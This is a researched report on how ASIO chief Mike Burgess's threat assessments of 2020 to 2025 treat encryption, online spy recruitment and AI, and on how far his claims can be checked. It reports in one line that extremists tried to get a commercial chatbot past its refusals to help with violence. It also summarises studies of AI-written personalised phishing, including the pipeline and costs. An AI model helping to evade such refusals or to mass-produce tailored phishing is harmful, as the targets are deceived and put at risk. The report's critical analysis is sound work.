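# Technology and AI in Mike Burgess's ASIO Annual Threat Assessments, 2020 to 2025

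## What the Annual Threat Assessment is and how far it can be checked

The Annual Threat Assessment is a public speech in which the head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, describes the threats ASIO sees to Australia. Mike Burgess, the Director-General of Security, gave the first in February 2020 and the seventh in June 2026. The speeches cover terrorism, espionage, foreign interference (covert meddling by foreign governments) and sabotage. They also cover the technologies that make these activities easier: encrypted messaging and social networks from the start, and increasingly artificial intelligence. Burgess has used them to say which threat ASIO ranks first, which for some years was espionage and foreign interference. Nearly all of what he says in the speeches rests on intelligence that the audience cannot see.

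### ASIO, its head and its remit

Prime Minister Ben Chifley set up ASIO in 1949, when fear of Soviet spies had led the United States and Britain to stop sharing intelligence with Australia. Its powers now come from the *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979* (the ASIO Act). ASIO collects and evaluates intelligence relevant to security, passes it on, advises ministers and vets people for security clearances. It cannot arrest or charge anyone, so any prosecution has to come through the police.

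Burgess took over ASIO in 2019 after running the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, and is the first person to have led both. The government reappointed him in 2024, according to Intelligence Online's *Mike Burgess, indétrônable gardien du temple d'une sécurité australienne sous tension* (2026).

Earlier directors-general rarely spoke outside closed briefings. Chifley had told Parliament that much of a security service's value lay in working quietly. Burgess broke with this practice in his first annual threat assessment speech, which The Strategist published as *ASIO director-general's annual threat assessment* (2020). He promised to get past "the bureaucratic language of annual reports" and said he personally believed in transparency.

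ASIO may not investigate whatever it likes. Burgess (2025), in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, lists the seven "heads of security" that the ASIO Act allows it to pursue:

- espionage
- foreign interference
- politically motivated violence, which includes terrorism
- the promotion of communal violence, meaning violence between groups within Australia
- sabotage
- attacks on Australia's defence system
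- serious threats to border integrity

Espionage is the theft or secret gathering of national security, economic or other information for a foreign state. One example from the 2020 speech is a visiting academic who settles into university life to collect intelligence.

All governments try to influence one another, and Burgess does not object when they do it openly. Influence becomes foreign interference when it is covert, deceptive, corrupting or threatening, serves a foreign power and runs against Australia's sovereignty and interests. In 2020 Burgess gave the example of a "sleeper" agent who lay dormant for years, then passed on information about dissidents in Australia, which led to the harassment of those dissidents and their relatives abroad. The ASIO Act's definition also covers clandestine activity "for intelligence purposes", so it includes a good deal of espionage. That may be why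 Burgess so often speaks of espionage and foreign interference together.

Politically motivated violence is a violent act or threat that is intended or likely to achieve a political objective. Vandalising an electoral office could count. It may not count as terrorism, which is narrower because the act or threat must aim to advance a political, religious or ideological cause through intimidation.

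The Act lists sabotage as one of the threats covered by "security", but does not define it in its main list of definitions. Burgess uses the word in its ordinary sense of deliberately disrupting or destroying something the country depends on, for example when a foreign state cuts off the power during a heatwave.

These headings overlap. In his 2026 speech, Burgess said that the firebombing of a synagogue can be criminal arson, foreign interference, the promotion of communal violence and politically motivated violence at once (reprinted in full in Gunaratna, 2026, *The changing Australian threat landscape*). Any ranking of threats by heading therefore depends partly on how ASIO classifies its cases.

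### The terrorism threat level

Australia publishes a threat scale only for terrorism. The Australian Government's *National Terrorism Threat Advisory System* has five levels: "not expected", "possible", "probable", "expected" and "certain". ASIO sets the current level. Burgess (2024) said in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024* that espionage and foreign interference would be at "certain" if they had such a scale, but this was a comparison, not an official rating.

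The definition of "probable" has varied. SBS's *Australia's terror alert system updated to five levels* reported that, when the government introduced the five levels, the term meant credible intelligence indicated that terrorists had both the intention and the capability to attack. The government's website now refers only to "a plausible threat". Burgess (2024), in *National Terrorism Threat Level*, defined it most exactly, as a greater than fifty per cent chance of an attack in Australia, or of attack planning, within twelve months.

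The level has changed twice in Burgess's time:

- On 28 November 2022 ASIO lowered it from "probable" to "possible". It was the first change since September 2014. The Department of Home Affairs' *National terrorism threat level* (2022) gave the reason as a fall in the number of violent extremists who intended to attack in Australia.
- On 5 August 2024 ASIO raised it back to "probable". Burgess said that more Australians were radicalising, and faster, and that politically motivated violence now stood beside espionage and foreign interference among ASIO's principal concerns.

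Later readers can at least check Burgess's version of "probable" against events, and it came true. In December 2024 attackers burned the Adass Israel synagogue in Melbourne, an attack the authorities later classed as terrorism. But the prediction was easy to fulfil, because attack planning counts as well as attacks, and Burgess had just reported eight attacks or disruptions involving alleged or possible terrorism in the previous four months. Bergin (2024), in *Terrorism threat system must be improved*, warned that the intelligence behind any such scale will always contain uncertainty, and that even a rating of "expected" would guarantee nothing.

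Burgess has since criticised the scale too. The threat level was still "probable" in December 2025, when two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney, and it was "probable" at the time of his June 2026 speech. Burgess said in that speech that violence was more likely than "probable" suggests, but that ASIO could not raise the level to "expected" without intelligence about a specific attack. ASIO is discussing changes to the scale with the Department of Home Affairs.

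### Cases, assessments and forecasts

A single speech mixes reports of events, assessments of intent and forecasts. In 2024 Burgess said that one nation state had repeatedly scanned water, transport and energy networks in Australia and other countries. Somebody outside ASIO could in principle confirm this report. Burgess also said that the government responsible was not planning sabotage but wanted lasting, undetected access. This is an assessment of its present intent, and two analysts with the same network logs could disagree about it. He then forecast that attacks on such systems were likely only during a conflict or close to one.

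A few of the cases Burgess reports can be checked against outside sources. He said in 2026 that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had directed arson attacks on Jewish sites in Australia, and that a former Australian resident living in Iraq had organised the attack on the Adass Israel synagogue. Iraqi authorities had already announced, in January 2026, the arrest of a man whom Australia wanted, and Gunaratna identifies him as the organiser. This supports Burgess's account only in part, because the Iraqi case concerns drugs. It shows that Australia was pursuing the man, but not who ordered the fire.

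Most cases come with much less information that can be checked. The best-known story in the 2024 speech was about a former politician recruited by a foreign intelligence service "several years ago". Burgess named neither the politician nor the country. He also said that several people involved in the service's schemes should be grateful that the espionage and foreign interference laws are not retrospective, which suggests that no court will ever test the account. Burgess usually does not name countries, though Russia and Iran are exceptions. Even in 2026, he did not name the state he held most responsible for hacking critical infrastructure.

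ASIO has reasons for its secrecy. In 2020 Burgess said that some inquiries find no threat at all, and that secrecy then protects an innocent person's reputation. Other details would expose ASIO's methods or endanger its officers and sources. The law also means that readers can rarely compare the speech with another insider's account. Under the ASIO Act, only the Director-General, or someone the Director-General authorises, may communicate intelligence on ASIO's behalf, and an officer who discloses information without approval risks ten years in prison.

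Figures are scarce and hard to use. Burgess said in 2024 that an ASIO-led taskforce against foreign interference had carried out more than 120 operations since mid-2020 and that successful disruptions had risen by 265 per cent. The speech gives no starting number for that increase. The count of foiled terrorist plots is more useful because it can be followed over time. It was 24 between 2014 and August 2024 and had reached 31 by June 2026, but ASIO decides what qualifies as a major plot.

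The forecasts in the speeches are also hard to check. The 2025 speech, built on ASIO's outlook to 2030, was the first to concentrate on the future. Burgess explained that ASIO's Futures Team charts trends rather than predicting events, much as a climate scientist anticipates a change in weather patterns and not a particular storm. This is reasonable, but a trend forecast without numbers is hard to prove wrong. Burgess listed several earlier forecasts that had proved correct, including the radicalisation of young people and the growth of conspiracy beliefs. He conceded that ASIO was not always right, but gave no example of a mistake. When he lowered the threat level in 2022, he said that it would almost certainly have to rise again. It did, but ASIO raised it, so the rise does not independently confirm his prediction.

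### What the speech is for

Burgess has been fairly open about his purposes. In 2024 he gave two reasons for declassifying the story of the foreign intelligence team behind the politician's recruitment. He wanted Australians to be able to recognise an approach and report it, and he wanted to disrupt the team's work. ASIO had already confronted the team's leader online, and Burgess wanted the leader's superiors to learn of this from his speech. In that respect the speech was part of the operation it described, so an operational purpose governed which details he disclosed and which he withheld.

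Deterrence is the more general form of the same idea. Burgess warned foreign spies in 2020 that ASIO would be "hunting" them, and has repeated versions of the warning since. He also uses the speeches to recruit, usually with a joking "shameless plug" for jobs at ASIO. The aim of building trust is harder to separate from the others. In the first speech he insisted at length that ASIO was not a law unto itself, and International Intrigue's *Australia's spooks just dropped an explosive annual 'Threat Assessment'* reads the 2024 speech partly as an effort to strengthen the agency's "social licence", meaning public acceptance of what it does.

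### The criticism and the reply

An agency that wants public support, legal powers and money has a motive to describe the world as dangerous, and ASIO also holds the evidence. It could exaggerate the danger without lying, through selection and emphasis alone. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *"Far-Left Activists", Antisemitism and Expanding Powers All Featured in ASIO's Threat Assessment* treats the growth of powers, alongside the threats, as a theme of the 2026 speech. Burgess had already linked the two in his first assessment, in 2020, when he defended a recent law on access to encrypted communications by saying that ASIO had needed it within ten days and that it had helped to prevent "a real risk of injury to Australians". He did not describe the case, so listeners had to take ASIO's word that the power had helped.

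Politicians can also use ASIO's judgements for their own purposes. Free Press Journal's *Australia Raises Terrorism Threat Level From 'Possible' To 'Probable'* reported that when the threat level rose in 2024, the Greens senator David Shoebridge accused the Prime Minister of exploiting the change politically and of lumping legitimate concerns together with extremism. International Intrigue described the public's response to the 2024 speech as largely uncritical and said Australia lacked a proper debate about what a free society gives up to its spies.

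ASIO's decision to lower the terrorism threat level in 2022 counts against the strongest version of this criticism, because an agency that wanted only to raise alarm would probably not have done so. Just after that decision, Barton (2022) argued in *Is the terrorism threat over?* that Burgess calibrates his public statements carefully and that they deserve close attention for that reason.

Burgess's own reply is to point to oversight. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official who reviews the intelligence agencies, has powers that Burgess compared in 2020 to those of a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. ASIO staff may give the Inspector-General secret information without committing an offence. The ASIO Act also bars the minister from overriding the Director-General's opinion on what advice ASIO should give, and requires the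 Director-General to keep the Leader of the Opposition informed. The Inspector-General, who is entitled to see the file on any case the Director-General describes, has often been in the audience. This oversight makes outright fabrication unlikely. It protects less well against exaggeration, because a finding that ASIO acted lawfully does not establish that espionage is at "extreme" levels.

Sympathetic analysts put more weight on the warnings' practical effects. The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) counts security clearance holders among Burgess's audiences and cites one who became suspicious of a supposed consultant, reported the contact and helped ASIO confront the person, who was a foreign spy. Nobody has shown that a speech prompted the report, but the argument does not depend on that. Advice to distrust a stranger who offers thousands of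 dollars for "inside" information is sound whichever country is paying, and it takes little effort to follow even if ASIO has overstated how common such offers are. A request for new powers deserves a higher standard of proof because granting it has greater consequences.

Occasionally someone with full access tests ASIO's account. After the Bondi attack, critics asked why ASIO had looked at the alleged attackers in 2019 and found no intention to engage in violent extremism. ASIO's *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026) called many of the claims about its handling of the case "baseless", relying on a review by an outsider who had seen all the records. The review is highly classified, but ASIO promised to give the full report to the Royal Commission into the attack and acknowledged that the Commissioner would reach her own conclusion.

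## 2020 to 2023: online recruitment, encryption and the move of espionage to first place

In his first assessment, on 24 February 2020, Burgess put terrorism ahead of espionage because threat to life "will always be our top priority". He said that the terrorist threat had "plateaued at an unacceptable level" and that ASIO was following twice as many terrorism leads as a year earlier. Espionage and foreign interference came second, although he described them as "unprecedented" and worse than at the height of the Cold War. He said that more foreign intelligence officers and their helpers were working in Australia than in those years, and that they had moved into parts of society that Cold War spies left alone. They wanted to change Australia's position in the world as well as learn its secrets.

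AI appears once, in passing, in the speech as The Strategist printed it. Burgess said ASIO still depends on human sources, the people who secretly give it information, "even in this fifth-generation world of hyperconnectivity, massive data and artificial intelligence", which led into one of his recruitment pitches.

In *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI Artificial Intelligence Master Class*, Burgess (2018) called himself "an enthusiastic amateur" who had worked with machine learning in cyber security and explored neural networks earlier in his career. Soon after he took over ASIO, he said that it collected so much data that it might miss something, and that data analytics would lower the risk, as ZDNet's *ASIO turning to AI to avoid missing things* reported. He was describing AI as a tool for ASIO's own analysts, while the technologies that worried him in 2020 were the internet, social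 networks, encryption and the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software.

### Recruitment at a distance

Burgess's main argument about technology in 2020 concerned how foreign services recruit sources. A service has to find someone with access to secrets, learn enough about that person to judge what might win them over, make contact and build trust. Burgess said this used to be slow, expensive and risky because an officer had to do it in person in Australia. ASIO might be watching, and it could expel an officer who approached the wrong person.

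Social networks made the early stages of recruitment easier. People publish their employers, careers and interests on professional networking sites, so a foreign service can look for promising targets without leaving its headquarters. An officer with a false profile can then use the same sites to send thousands of friend or networking requests "with the click of a mouse", and the people who receive them have little reason to suspect one more stranger. A success rate of, say, one in a thousand would be far too low for an officer working face to face in Canberra, but good enough for one at a desk abroad.

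Burgess also said that foreign services were turning to the internet partly because ASIO and its partners had made traditional recruitment in Australia harder and riskier. If he was right, some of the growth in online approaches came from this change in method, and that growth would overstate the growth in espionage as a whole.

By 2021 Burgess was saying that a spy who would once have sidled up to a target in a train station was now more likely to send a friend request or a job offer. *Australia's evolving national security threats*, a summary by the law firm NGM, quotes the passage. By 2021 ASIO had also launched *Think Before You Link*, a campaign to warn people about approaches on social media.

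In his 2022 speech, Burgess said that over two years foreign spies had targeted thousands of Australians with access to sensitive information. The Strategist's *ASIO chief flags alarming increase in children lured to extremism* sets out the sequence he described: a harmless-looking approach such as a job offer, then direct messages on an encrypted platform or a meeting in person, then the recruitment pitch. He had warned about professional networking sites before, but The Canberra Times quoted him as saying that the threat had spread during the pandemic, with a jump in suspicious approaches on messaging services such as WhatsApp. ASIO was also tracking approaches on the dating apps Tinder, Bumble and Hinge. The warning about networking sites also applies to dating apps, because users describe themselves to strangers and expect to move on to a private conversation.

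These claims are hard to check. iTnews' *ASIO warns of increased online threat landscape* pointed out that Burgess did not reveal how ASIO tracked approaches on dating apps, and Hinge declined to comment when techpartner.news' *Head spy flags more ‘proactive approach’ to cyber threats against companies* asked whether it knew of any. Britain's domestic security service, MI5, reported the same pattern. In *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021*, its head, McCallum (2021), spoke of more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites in the United Kingdom. That makes it less likely that ASIO invented or misread the trend, though MI5 has similar reasons to publicise it. Both services were counting approaches, which are easy to send in large numbers, so the totals don't show how many people the spies recruited.

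### What the encryption figures measure

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, not the company that carries it. A warrant that once let ASIO listen to a conversation through a telephone company may now produce only scrambled data. To read the messages, ASIO has to get into a device at one end or persuade someone in the conversation to help.

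In 2020 Burgess said that encrypted communications damaged ASIO's intelligence coverage in nine out of ten priority counter-terrorism cases. A year later he put the figure at 97 per cent, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Australia’s spy agency drums up wartime atmosphere* (2021), an article hostile to ASIO. Burgess repeated that figure in April 2024, in remarks published by ASIO (2024), and said it had since risen to "virtually 100%".

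These figures are the shares of cases in which encryption did some damage. They do not measure how much damage it did or how many plots ASIO missed. A case in which ASIO could read nothing would count the same as one in which it lost access to a single chat group but had an informant in it. Burgess did not give the number of cases, so 97 per cent could mean 29 out of 30 or 290 out of 300. ASIO also decides which cases have priority and what counts as damage.

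The rise from 90 to 97 per cent probably reflects the spread of ordinary messaging apps as much as any growing skill among terrorists. Popular messaging services increasingly encrypt everything by default, so even a suspect who takes no precautions has protected messages. This is still a problem for ASIO, whatever the suspects intended. But the percentage is so close to 100 that it shows very little about whether the problem is getting worse. It also covers only terrorism, and although Burgess said that ASIO faced "even more sophisticated targets" in counter-espionage, he gave no percentage for them.

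### The Assistance and Access Act

Parliament had already responded to the problem with the *Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018*. The Act lets agencies ask technology and communications companies for voluntary help, or order them to give help they can already give. The Attorney-General can order a company to build a new capability. No order may require a "systemic weakness", which roughly means a flaw that would endanger users other than the target. Agencies still need a warrant to read private communications.

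Burgess argued in 2020 that technology "should not be beyond the rule of law". He said that encryption had advanced faster than ASIO's technical ability to monitor threats, and that the Act restored some of that ability while protecting ordinary users' privacy. As evidence, he said that ASIO had used the new powers within ten days (iTnews, *ASIO boss Burgess says crypto busting laws used within 10 days*). This early use shows that ASIO wanted the powers, but not whether it could have prevented the harm without them.

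He also joked that "the internet did not break as a result". A year without a public disaster counts against the most alarmist predictions, but it is little evidence against the more serious worry that a company forced to help one investigation may create a weakness that others find later.

The coverage figures also don't show that the Act failed, even though the 90 per cent dates from a year after it came into force and the 97 per cent from a year after that. The Act could have helped ASIO recover a good deal of material in many cases, and each of them would still count as damaged.

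### Early remarks on online radicalisation

In 2020 Burgess also said that terrorists used the internet to spread propaganda, win people over and give practical advice on attacks. He said that extremists were trying to recruit children as young as 13 or 14, and he named The Base, an extreme right-wing online forum with Australian members.

The pandemic strengthened this concern. In its annual report for 2020–21, ASIO (2021) judged that lockdowns had "probably" exposed more people to violent extremists online. It also described how private messaging could contribute by letting a recruiter speak directly to a vulnerable person and harden that person's beliefs, out of sight of anyone who might disagree. ASIO noted that friends and older associates also continued to radicalise minors in person.

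In its annual report a year later, ASIO (2022) said that violent rhetoric online "does not generally translate to actual violence". But it added that when a large group sees violence as a normal response to government policy, the chance that "an individual somewhere" will act on it probably rises. That may well be true of the population as a whole, but it gives ASIO almost no help in identifying the individual. ASIO also said that some foreign powers were spreading COVID-19 disinformation in the same online groups to cause division, so foreign interference and extremism were starting to reach the same audience.

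### 2021: a forecast about the ranking

Burgess gave his second assessment on 17 March 2021. The full texts of this speech and the next two were not available for this report, which relies on press reports, summaries and his statements to the Senate. These sources cover much of what he said but may leave out some of his remarks, so how much he said about AI is uncertain. According to NGM, he spoke in 2021 of using machine learning and data analytics to streamline ASIO's own operations. Press coverage in 2022 and 2023 concentrated on spies, social media and messaging apps.

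The ranking had not changed yet. Five days after the speech, Burgess summarised the threats for senators in ASIO's *Director-General Opening Statement* (2021). Terrorism, which he listed under "threats to life", was still at "probable", while espionage and foreign interference, listed under "threats to our way of life", were at an "unacceptably high level". He did not predict in the statement which would come first.

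Within days of the speech, Burgess told The Australian that espionage and foreign interference would replace terrorism as the country's greatest security threat by 2025. World Socialist Web Site reported that he linked this to global strategic conflict, mainly the competition between the United States and China. In the same interview he warned about pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a network in order to disrupt it later. His examples of targets included power grids, phone networks and water supplies. In its annual report, ASIO allowed slightly longer, expecting espionage to overtake terrorism "over the next five years". Burgess repeated the forecast to the Senate without a date, in ASIO's opening statement for the supplementary hearings of 2021–22.

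In an ASIO opening statement at the 2021–22 budget hearings, Burgess told senators that the terrorism threat level was "unlikely to be lowered in the foreseeable future". That turned out to be wrong, as he lowered it in November 2022.

### 2022: espionage takes first place

The ranking changed much sooner than forecast. On 9 February 2022, less than a year after the interview, Burgess announced that espionage and foreign interference had replaced terrorism as ASIO's "principal security concern", as Lai recorded in a briefing for the Australian Parliament. This is weak evidence that ASIO forecasts well, because ASIO both made the forecast and decided when it had come true.

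Burgess said that terrorism remained a key threat and that some of the spying came from "friends with sharp elbows". SBS's *'Puppeteer's' plan to undermine an Australian election foiled, ASIO boss reveals* reported that ASIO had disrupted a plot to interfere in an election and a network that had targeted senior officials, academics, business executives and members of a diaspora community.

In its annual report for 2021–22, ASIO confirmed that espionage had overtaken terrorism as its main concern and explained why. Fewer violent extremists had both the intention and the ability to attack in Australia than at the peak of Islamic State's global campaign, and the counter-terrorism caseload was "moderating". Meanwhile, several countries were aggressively seeking information about Australia's military capabilities, economic and policy priorities, and research. ASIO expected them to take a particular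 interest in AUKUS, the defence pact Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, and in the Quad, which joins Australia with the United States, Japan and India.

The fall in terrorism probably had more to do with when the ranking changed than the headlines suggested. Espionage was already "unprecedented" in 2020, when it ranked second, so a high level of spying had not been enough to put it first. But ASIO moved terrorism down while the terrorism threat level was still "probable", and the level stayed there for another nine months.

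Espionage and terrorism do different kinds of harm, and Burgess offered no common measure for comparing a stolen defence secret with a knife attack. "Principal security concern" seems to be an overall judgement about how much harmful activity ASIO was seeing and where it was heading. ASIO's language about threats to life softened at around the same time. They were its "top priority" in the 2020 speech, but "a priority" in both of the annual reports that followed. The change may be no more than loose drafting, but the new wording allowed for espionage to rank first.

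The question came up again after the Bondi attack in December 2025, when Burgess had to defend how ASIO had divided its resources. In the June 2026 speech printed by Hiru News (2026), he said that counter-terrorism had remained a priority even while espionage was surging, and cited his 2022 assessment as proof. He added that almost twice as many officers worked on counter-terrorism in 2025 as in 2005, but that comparison doesn't show staffing levels in the years when espionage ranked first. He also said that ASIO increased its counter-terrorism resources when it raised the threat level in 2024, but this doesn't show whether they had risen or fallen between 2022 and then.

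### 2023: more Australians targeted than ever

By the fourth assessment, on 21 February 2023, the terrorism threat level had fallen to "possible". Eight days earlier, Burgess had told the Senate that espionage and foreign interference remained the principal concern (ASIO, 2023). In the assessment, he said that more Australians were being targeted than at any time in the country's history. He described "more hostile foreign intelligence services, more spies, more targeting, more harm", as quoted in The Independent's *Australian spy boss details unprecedented espionage danger*, along with more ASIO investigations and disruptions.

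Some of these increases are better evidence than others. Investigations and disruptions depend on ASIO's own effort, and the government had announced an extra $1.25 billion over ten years for ASIO in May 2021. An agency with more money and better data tools will find more spies even if their number stays the same. The claim about "more spies" is harder to reconcile with ASIO's annual report for 2020–21, which credited the agency's work with "a significant reduction" in foreign spies and their helpers in the country. Both statements can be true, because Australia's borders had reopened in the meantime and the later claim may include officers who target Australians from abroad. But Burgess's audience had no figures to distinguish a real rise from a change in what ASIO was counting.

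Most of the new detail in 2023 was about who the targets were. The BBC's *Australia has taken out 'hive' of spies, security chief says* reported that a highly trained group of undercover operatives had studied judges, journalists and veterans as possible recruits. Burgess was more cautious about the judges. In a passage quoted by The Mandarin's *Public servants, judiciary targeted by spies, says Burgess*, he said that a small number of judicial figures had received suspicious approaches, but that ASIO had not established that foreign intelligence services were behind them.

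South China Morning Post (2023) reported that online targeting of people who worked in the defence industry had risen since September 2021, the month AUKUS was announced. A new military programme worth spying on can explain why the rise began then, but the ease of using social networks cannot, because they had been just as easy to use in August.

### Technology as cause or means

That example fits the way Burgess usually explained espionage, which was to treat the motives as political and the internet as a method. In 2020 he listed why foreign services targeted Australia: its strategic position and alliances, its strength in science and technology, the expertise in its economy, and the rebuilding of its defence forces. He mentioned cheap social networking only later in the speech, when he described how the services worked. ASIO made the same distinction in 2021, when it described attempts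 at espionage and interference as "enabled and accelerated by technology".

No government started spying on Australia because of a networking site, but technology did cause part of the increase in espionage by making it cheaper to approach people. Burgess called the threat unprecedented because of its "scale, breadth and ambition". Ambition depends on what governments want, but scale and breadth depend heavily on what each approach costs. A service that can contact thousands of people for almost nothing will try many who would never have been worth the price of a plane ticket. Burgess also said that the shift to working and socialising online during the pandemic had helped to accelerate online threats, and foreign governments did not need new motives for that to happen.

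The cases Burgess chose to describe were much more old-fashioned. The sleeper agent of 2020 had spent years building community and business links in Australia. The spy ring of 2021 cultivated politicians and recruited a government employee with access to details of defence technology, and ASIO removed the foreign officers from the country. The network of 2022 and the "hive" of 2023 also worked on Australian soil. This may be because ASIO can confront and expel a spy in Canberra but not someone sending messages from abroad, which makes online cases less compelling to describe. Still, the evidence for mass online recruitment in these years consists of totals and warnings, while the cases with any detail involve contact in person.

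Terrorism best shows that technology did not drive ASIO's ranking of threats. Between 2020 and 2022, encryption spread further through ASIO's counter-terrorism cases and the pandemic pushed more people towards extremist material online. Both changes should have made terrorism a greater worry, but it lost first place because fewer people in Australia had both the intention and the ability to carry out an attack.

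## 2024: AI as hype, opportunity and threat

In his Annual Threat Assessment of 28 February 2024, Burgess again ranked espionage and foreign interference first and explained how one foreign team recruits Australians online. The full text contains neither "AI" nor "artificial intelligence". On 24 April, Burgess (2024) told the National Press Club in Canberra that AI would allow "a step change in adversary capability".

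Burgess's February and April speeches had different purposes, though the threat probably hadn't changed much in the eight weeks between them. In February he mostly described what ASIO had already seen. In April he and Reece Kershaw, the commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, came to talk about technology and ask technology companies for help. Burgess started with AI because it was the "tech de jour".

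Burgess's February remark that espionage would rate "certain" is less informative than it sounds, because foreign spies are always at work in a country like Australia and that rating would have been right in almost any year since 1949. His examples of harm are more useful. In one plot, which needed no advanced technology, someone working for a foreign government looked for a critic's home address and bank details, hired a subcontractor to photograph the house and asked what it would cost to have the subcontractor "take severe action".

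Burgess also described the "potentially deadly dilemma" of putting more resources into countering espionage while keeping a strong counter-terrorism capability. He acknowledged this trade-off publicly almost two years before the Bondi attack.

### How the A-team recruited Australians

"A-team", short for "Australia team", was ASIO's name for a unit in an unnamed foreign intelligence service that treated Australia as its priority target. Burgess described its usual method:

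1. The spies searched professional networking sites for Australians with access to privileged information. Some people in defence projects made this easy by naming their team, their program and the technologies they worked on.
2. They approached these people under false names such as Sophy, Amy, Ben and Eric. They posed as consultants, headhunters, academics or local officials, and claimed to work for fictional companies such as "Data 31".
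3. They offered thousands of dollars for reports on subjects such as trade, foreign policy or defence, and sometimes more for "inside" information.
4. If the target was interested, they tried to move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app.
5. They might then offer a trip overseas to meet in person.

In one example Burgess gave, "Sophy" offered part-time consulting work to a man he called Ian. She asked whether he had contacts in government, suggested that he not mention who he was working for, and proposed an all-expenses-paid meeting abroad. ASIO intervened before Ian disclosed any secrets. Such offers probably work because the first task looks like ordinary paid research, which a person can accept without feeling like a spy.

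Burgess called this kind of espionage "low-cost, low-risk, low-effort" and said that an intelligence service could send hundreds of friend requests a day. On one networking site alone, 14,000 Australians advertised that they had a security clearance or worked in intelligence. Asked in April whether public servants were ready for AI to scale up foreign interference, Burgess said they were probably more aware of the threat than other Australians, The Canberra Times reported.

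The A-team's successes, as far as Burgess described them, still depended heavily on meeting people. The team invited Australian academics and political figures to a conference overseas, where spies posing as bureaucrats openly asked who had access to government documents. A few weeks later, one academic began supplying information about Australia's defence priorities. An aspiring politician described his party's factions and named its rising members.

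Exposure did not necessarily stop the team either. Scott (2024), an adviser at the Australian National University's National Security College, pointed out that ASIO's earlier warning to the team's leader had evidently failed, since Burgess then felt the need to repeat it in public. Fake profiles are easy to replace, so an intelligence service can keep operating after losing several.

### What Burgess said AI would do

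At the Press Club, Burgess described AI as "HOT: equal parts Hype, Opportunity and Threat". The hype was that promoters claimed more than AI could do, and he said much of what they called AI wasn't AI. The opportunity was that AI would likely benefit everything from the economy to health care. The threat was that it would make spies and extremists more productive too.

He made nine main claims about security, and his choice of verbs shows which were reports and which were forecasts.

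| Claim | Burgess's wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Extremists abroad sought help with violence from a commercial chatbot and tried to get round its refusals | "already asking" | Event |
| ASIO uses AI itself | "for a number of years now" | Event |
| Adversaries become much more capable | "will allow" | Forecast |
| Radicalisation becomes easier and faster | "is likely to" | Forecast |
| The volume of espionage rises | "anticipate" | Forecast |
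| States want more personal data for their own AI, and more information about rivals' AI | "will be more motivated" | Forecast |
| Spies tailor their approaches to each person | "will likely empower" | Forecast |
| Adversaries search large data sets for weaknesses in people, software and infrastructure | "will have a powerful tool" | Forecast |
| Disinformation becomes more plentiful, credible and effective | "will facilitate" | Forecast |

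Burgess described only one adversary activity that had already happened, the one involving extremists, and he did not say whether they got anything useful. He called the dangers "likelihoods" that ASIO was monitoring and gave no dates or quantities for them.

Burgess usually treated technology as a means of spying, but his forecast about states' motives also presented AI as a reason to spy. A state that wants to build better AI may steal a rival's designs and collect personal data in bulk, including data on people who know no secrets.

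The forecast about tailored approaches is the easiest to test, because Burgess tied it to the A-team. He said the team had used a "cookie-cutter" pitch and that AI would probably enable "much more bespoke, personalised social engineering". Social engineering means manipulating a person into giving away information or access.

### What personalised messages would add

Suppose, for illustration, that the A-team sends 300 identical approaches a day and that one person in a hundred replies. The team would reach all 14,000 of the Australians on that networking site in 47 days and receive 140 replies. It would then have to look elsewhere or try the same people again. If personalised messages doubled the reply rate, the total would be 280. In a small country with a limited number of people worth recruiting, improving the messages may therefore gain more replies than sending more of them.

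*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured how personalisation affects phishing in a test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link or hand over information. Starting with only an email address, the researchers' program searched the web for the person, used small AI models to turn the first five results into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email containing a link. Many of the emails were conference invitations or proposals to collaborate, which resemble the A-team's lures. For comparison, a researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, and other employees received one of two generic emails.

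In the headline result, 10.0 per cent of the people sent a personalised AI email clicked on the link, against 3.9 per cent for generic emails. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of personalisation. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who may have differed in other ways. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of employees who did have public information, and that gives a fairer test:

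| Email, among people with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by AI or a person | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

On these figures, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The generic group was small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.25 to 2.5. Some of the difference may also come from the subject of the emails, because people may find conference invitations more appealing than the password warning and staff survey used in the generic ones. If the A-team's reply rate rose by the same proportion, its 14,000 approaches would bring about 250 replies instead of 140.

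The saving in labour is larger. The researcher took seven minutes to write each email by hand, so writing 300 a day would take 35 hours and need more than four people. The program took about 45 seconds per email, at a cost of about three US cents, and could write 300 in under four hours on a single graphics processor for about nine dollars.

Emails written by people still did more than twice as well as the AI ones. An intelligence service pursuing a few senior officials can spend seven minutes on each, and probably much longer. Czybik and colleagues thought their method would mainly attract criminals who want broad success rather than particular victims. The A-team falls between these two kinds of attacker, since it wanted people with access but approached them in bulk with a standard message.

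The gap between AI and human writers has probably narrowed since. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own computer and were far weaker than the best available in 2026, and the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. In a smaller experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 54 per cent of recipients clicked on fully automated personalised emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for the control emails. But only 101 people were divided among four groups, so the matching rates for AI and experts could easily be due to chance.

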